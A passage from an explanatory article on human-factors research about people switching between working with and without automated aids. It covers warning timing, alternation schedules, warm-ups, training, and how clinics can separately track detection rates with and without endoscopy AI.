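A system that prompts people to switch also needs a rule for when to prompt them. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, a study by George Mason University and the US Naval Research Laboratory, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues examined how the timing of a warning affects people's errors. Forty-five students guided five simulated drones around hazards, which could flash to warn that a drone was heading for them. For one group, a hazard flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, on average 41 seconds before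 the drone could reach it. For the other group, it flashed only once the students' eye movements suggested that they would not deal with the danger in time, which left 27 seconds on average.

The number of times drones were damaged did not differ significantly between the early and late warnings, but the reasons did. With the early warning, students more often looked at the danger, dealt with something else first and did not return in time. With the late warning, they more often failed to look at the danger at all, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

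These were failures of planning, memory and attention, not mode errors, because the aid did not change mode. But they suggest that people may forget an early notice that their AI is about to stop, and overlook a late one. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that more than one cue might help. Cues also need to be accurate. In an earlier experiment with 22 students, participants looked at 61 percent of correct warnings but only 25 percent of warnings that flashed on a random hazard.

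### How often to alternate

Alternating can help, even if each switch can cause errors. The main evidence comes from *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand over three half-hour sessions while automation monitored the engines. They also had to catch the automation's failures, and every group caught few of them in the first 40 minutes.

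One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only participants who had been doing poorly did so, and the control groups kept the automation throughout. When the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than the control groups did.

This is evidence about automation complacency rather than mode errors. A manual period improved how people supervised a working aid, but that doesn't mean it would improve their work when the aid is missing. The manual period may have reminded participants what an engine fault looks like, or just broken the monotony. A comparison group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated task would help distinguish these explanations.

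People also check an aid more carefully when its quality varies. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 12 people automation that alternated every ten minutes between catching 56 and 88 percent of faults. After 40 minutes, these people were catching more than 80 percent of the faults the automation missed. Another 12 people, whose automation stayed at either 56 or 88 percent, caught far fewer. The result suggests that people keep checking an aid when they regularly see it fail, though nobody should make an aid worse on purpose.

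The opposing risk is carryover, in which people do worse at manual work after a period of automation. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) looked for it in 24 non-pilots. Eighteen worked manually for ten minutes, then with one of three tasks automated, then manually again, and repeated the sequence four times. The other six never had automation. The researchers found no sign of carryover, but each task was automated for only six people, and averaging over ten minutes could hide a brief dip. Ten minutes is also too short to form the kind of habit a doctor develops over months. According to the 1992 report, the effects of longer cycles remained to be seen.

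Much faster alternation seems to improve performance but require more effort. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, had six pilots keep a moving crosshair on a target while control of the task alternated between the pilot and automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots tracked most accurately with the 15-second cycle, probably because their accuracy declined the longer they tracked by hand. They also reported more mental effort and time pressure with this cycle, although these differences were not quite significant. Scallen and colleagues conclude that very short cycles are disruptive, which conflicts with their tracking results. They recommend a minimum time between switches to stop a system flipping back and forth when a person's workload is close to the threshold.

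| Schedule | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A change every 15 to 60 seconds | Six pilots | Most accurate at 15 seconds, perhaps with more effort |
| A change every 10 minutes | 24 people who were not pilots | No cost found on return to manual work |
| One 10-minute manual period in 90 minutes | Participants in a flight simulation | Better detection of automation failures afterwards |
| AI on some days or in some rooms | Endoscopists in Poland and Japan | Unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan |
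| One block of months with AI, then none | Endoscopists in Norway | No clear loss after AI |
| A warm-up after each change | Apparently nobody | Unknown |

None of these studies counted mode errors, and none compared long blocks with daily alternation in the same people.

A simple calculation shows what the choice between long blocks and frequent alternation depends on. Suppose a doctor works with AI on 100 days a year, in runs of L days, and returns to unassisted work after each run. If a return after L days causes h(L) extra errors on average, the total for the year is

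100 × h(L) ÷ L

Runs of one day mean 100 returns a year, and runs of 20 days mean five. The longer runs cause fewer errors unless a return after 20 days causes at least 20 times as many errors as a return after one. Habits strengthen with use but probably level off, so long runs may well cause fewer mode errors. However, they give doctors less regular practice at working alone and concentrate the risk on the first few patients after each return. The better schedule depends on whether habit or loss of skill is the bigger problem, and on how quickly people recover after a switch.

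A schedule with predictable changes should also be easier to follow. Montgomery notes that switching at planned points reduces the loss of mode awareness that comes with rapid, reactive switching. Using AI only in certain rooms, as the Japanese hospital did, goes further because the doctor can tell the mode from the room.

### Warming up after a change

A warm-up might reduce the harm from each switch without changing the schedule. For example, a radiologist returning to unassisted work could read a few old images with known diagnoses before reading any new ones. European guidance recommends something similar for pilots who fly two types of helicopter in one duty period, but no published experiment appears to have tested a warm-up for people who alternate between working with and without an aid.

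In an experiment by Scallen and colleagues, three of the five pilots who answered in full said they could not track as well as possible immediately after the automation handed back control. The pilots also tended to manage fuel less well in the first 15 seconds after the switch when the tracking was difficult. This suggests that switching control of one task can impair performance on another.

Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, had 48 people do similar flight tasks with tracking automation that failed half the time. People told to put tracking first tracked slightly more accurately in the first two seconds after a failure, but they responded to fewer signals in the other tasks than people told to treat all the tasks as equally important. Removing other duties for a short time after a switch may therefore work better than telling people to concentrate harder.

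The amount of work the aid does may also matter. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulated air traffic control, people were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed if they had been using a lower degree of automation. People who hand over more of the job may therefore need a longer warm-up.

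A few practice cases may not be enough to change an established habit. The radiologists who gave up AI reported more lung nodules after three months without it. If that was because a habit faded, a five-minute warm-up would probably not have been enough for them. People would at least know from a warm-up which mode they are in, which might be enough when the problem is mode confusion.

### What training changes

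Training can correct false beliefs about an aid without changing what people do. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes two experiments on driver assistance with 60 people each. In the first, everyone learned what lane keeping and adaptive cruise control do, separately and together, how to switch them on and off, and where they are unreliable. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another received extra lessons on staying attentive and not expecting too much of the technology. The second experiment compared video training with training in a real car, and watching a demonstration with taking part.

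Every kind of training generally improved people's knowledge. In the first experiment, feedback produced the largest gains, and in the second experiment, training in a car taught people more than video did. Participants then drove in a simulator and faced situations that the assistance could not handle. No type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but not consistently.

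Every group received some training, so the driving results compare kinds of training and can't show whether training is better than none. With 15 to 20 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed moderate differences. Drivers who left the assistance on where it doesn't work may have been relying on help they didn't have, but the published summary doesn't report whether they knew at that moment that they had to intervene. They may have had inert knowledge, which people have but don't apply when they need it, like some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator.

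Practising without advance notice may make knowledge more usable. In the Emirates exercise with the disabled go-around switch, pilots were told beforehand that the autothrottle was off, so they learned what to do but not how to notice the problem. Training for people who alternate could use simulated cases, which put nobody at risk, and sometimes turn the aid off without an announcement. Each person could then get feedback on how long they took to notice.

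The main European guidance for endoscopists does not go that far. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) presents six statements from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Under these statements, endoscopists should have basic skills before using AI, understand how it works, know the biases that affect people who use it, and not rely on it exclusively. The society should develop practical courses with approved systems, and hospitals should monitor quality before, during and after they introduce AI.

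Between 90 and 99 percent of the experts who voted agreed with each statement. But the votes don't measure effectiveness, and Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested training in how to interact with AI. The statements concern doctors who are working with AI, and none covers how to tell whether the AI is running or how to work on days without it.

In a reply titled *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing the problem. They suggest defining the specific skills needed to work with AI and using simulated cases in which doctor and AI disagree. They also compare AI to an existing guidance display, which trainees learn to use alongside what they see and feel, and can manage without. They offer no data on how well trainees adapt when the display is missing. A doctor would also notice a missing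 display more easily than missing AI marks on a screen with no polyps.

### What an organisation can measure

Until better experiments exist, organisations can check their own work for these problems. The most basic step is to report assisted and unassisted results separately. The European curriculum calls for monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI, but an overall rate can rise while unassisted work gets worse. Here are invented figures for a clinic that uses AI for 80 percent of its colonoscopies.

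| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before AI | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| First year with AI, all examinations | 1,000 | 320 | 32% |
| AI on | 800 | 272 | 34% |
| AI off | 200 | 48 | 24% |
| AI off, first two after each switch | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| AI off, all later ones | 120 | 36 | 30% |

Patients examined without AI are worse off than patients were the year before. But the clinic's overall rate rises from 30 to 32 percent, so its managers would probably conclude that AI had helped.

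With only 200 unassisted examinations, the fall from 30 to 24 percent just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a small clinic may need to combine data from several years or from other clinics. The patients examined with and without AI must also be comparable. If doctors turn AI off for certain kinds of patient, or if it tends to fail on difficult images, the assisted and unassisted rates will differ for reasons unrelated to habit.

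The last two rows of the table show why the clinic should count the first cases after a switch separately. In this example, the whole decline comes from the first two examinations after each of 40 switches. That pattern would fit a fading habit better than deskilling, which should affect later examinations too. But the first patients of the day may differ from later ones, and doctors may be less alert early in the morning. The clinic should therefore also compare first and later examinations on days with AI. It should decide how many cases count as "first" before looking at the results, so that it can't choose the number that makes the difference look largest.

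A clinic can test whether doctors know which mode they are in, which detection rates do not measure, by occasionally hiding the mode indicator and asking, "Is the AI running now?" The checks should take place mostly when the AI is off. If it runs 95 percent of the time, someone who always assumes it is on will answer 95 percent of randomly timed checks correctly but will be wrong whenever it is off, which is when the mistake matters. Zero wrong answers in 100 checks is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. Frequent checks will also remind people to look at the indicator, which improves safety but lowers the measured error rate.

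The right remedy depends on the combination of these measurements. If people often name the wrong mode when asked, the clinic should improve the indicator or the way it announces changes. If they know the mode but do badly in the first few cases, it could try a warm-up or a different schedule. If they know the AI is off but do badly all day without it, and did well before it was introduced, they probably need more unassisted practice.
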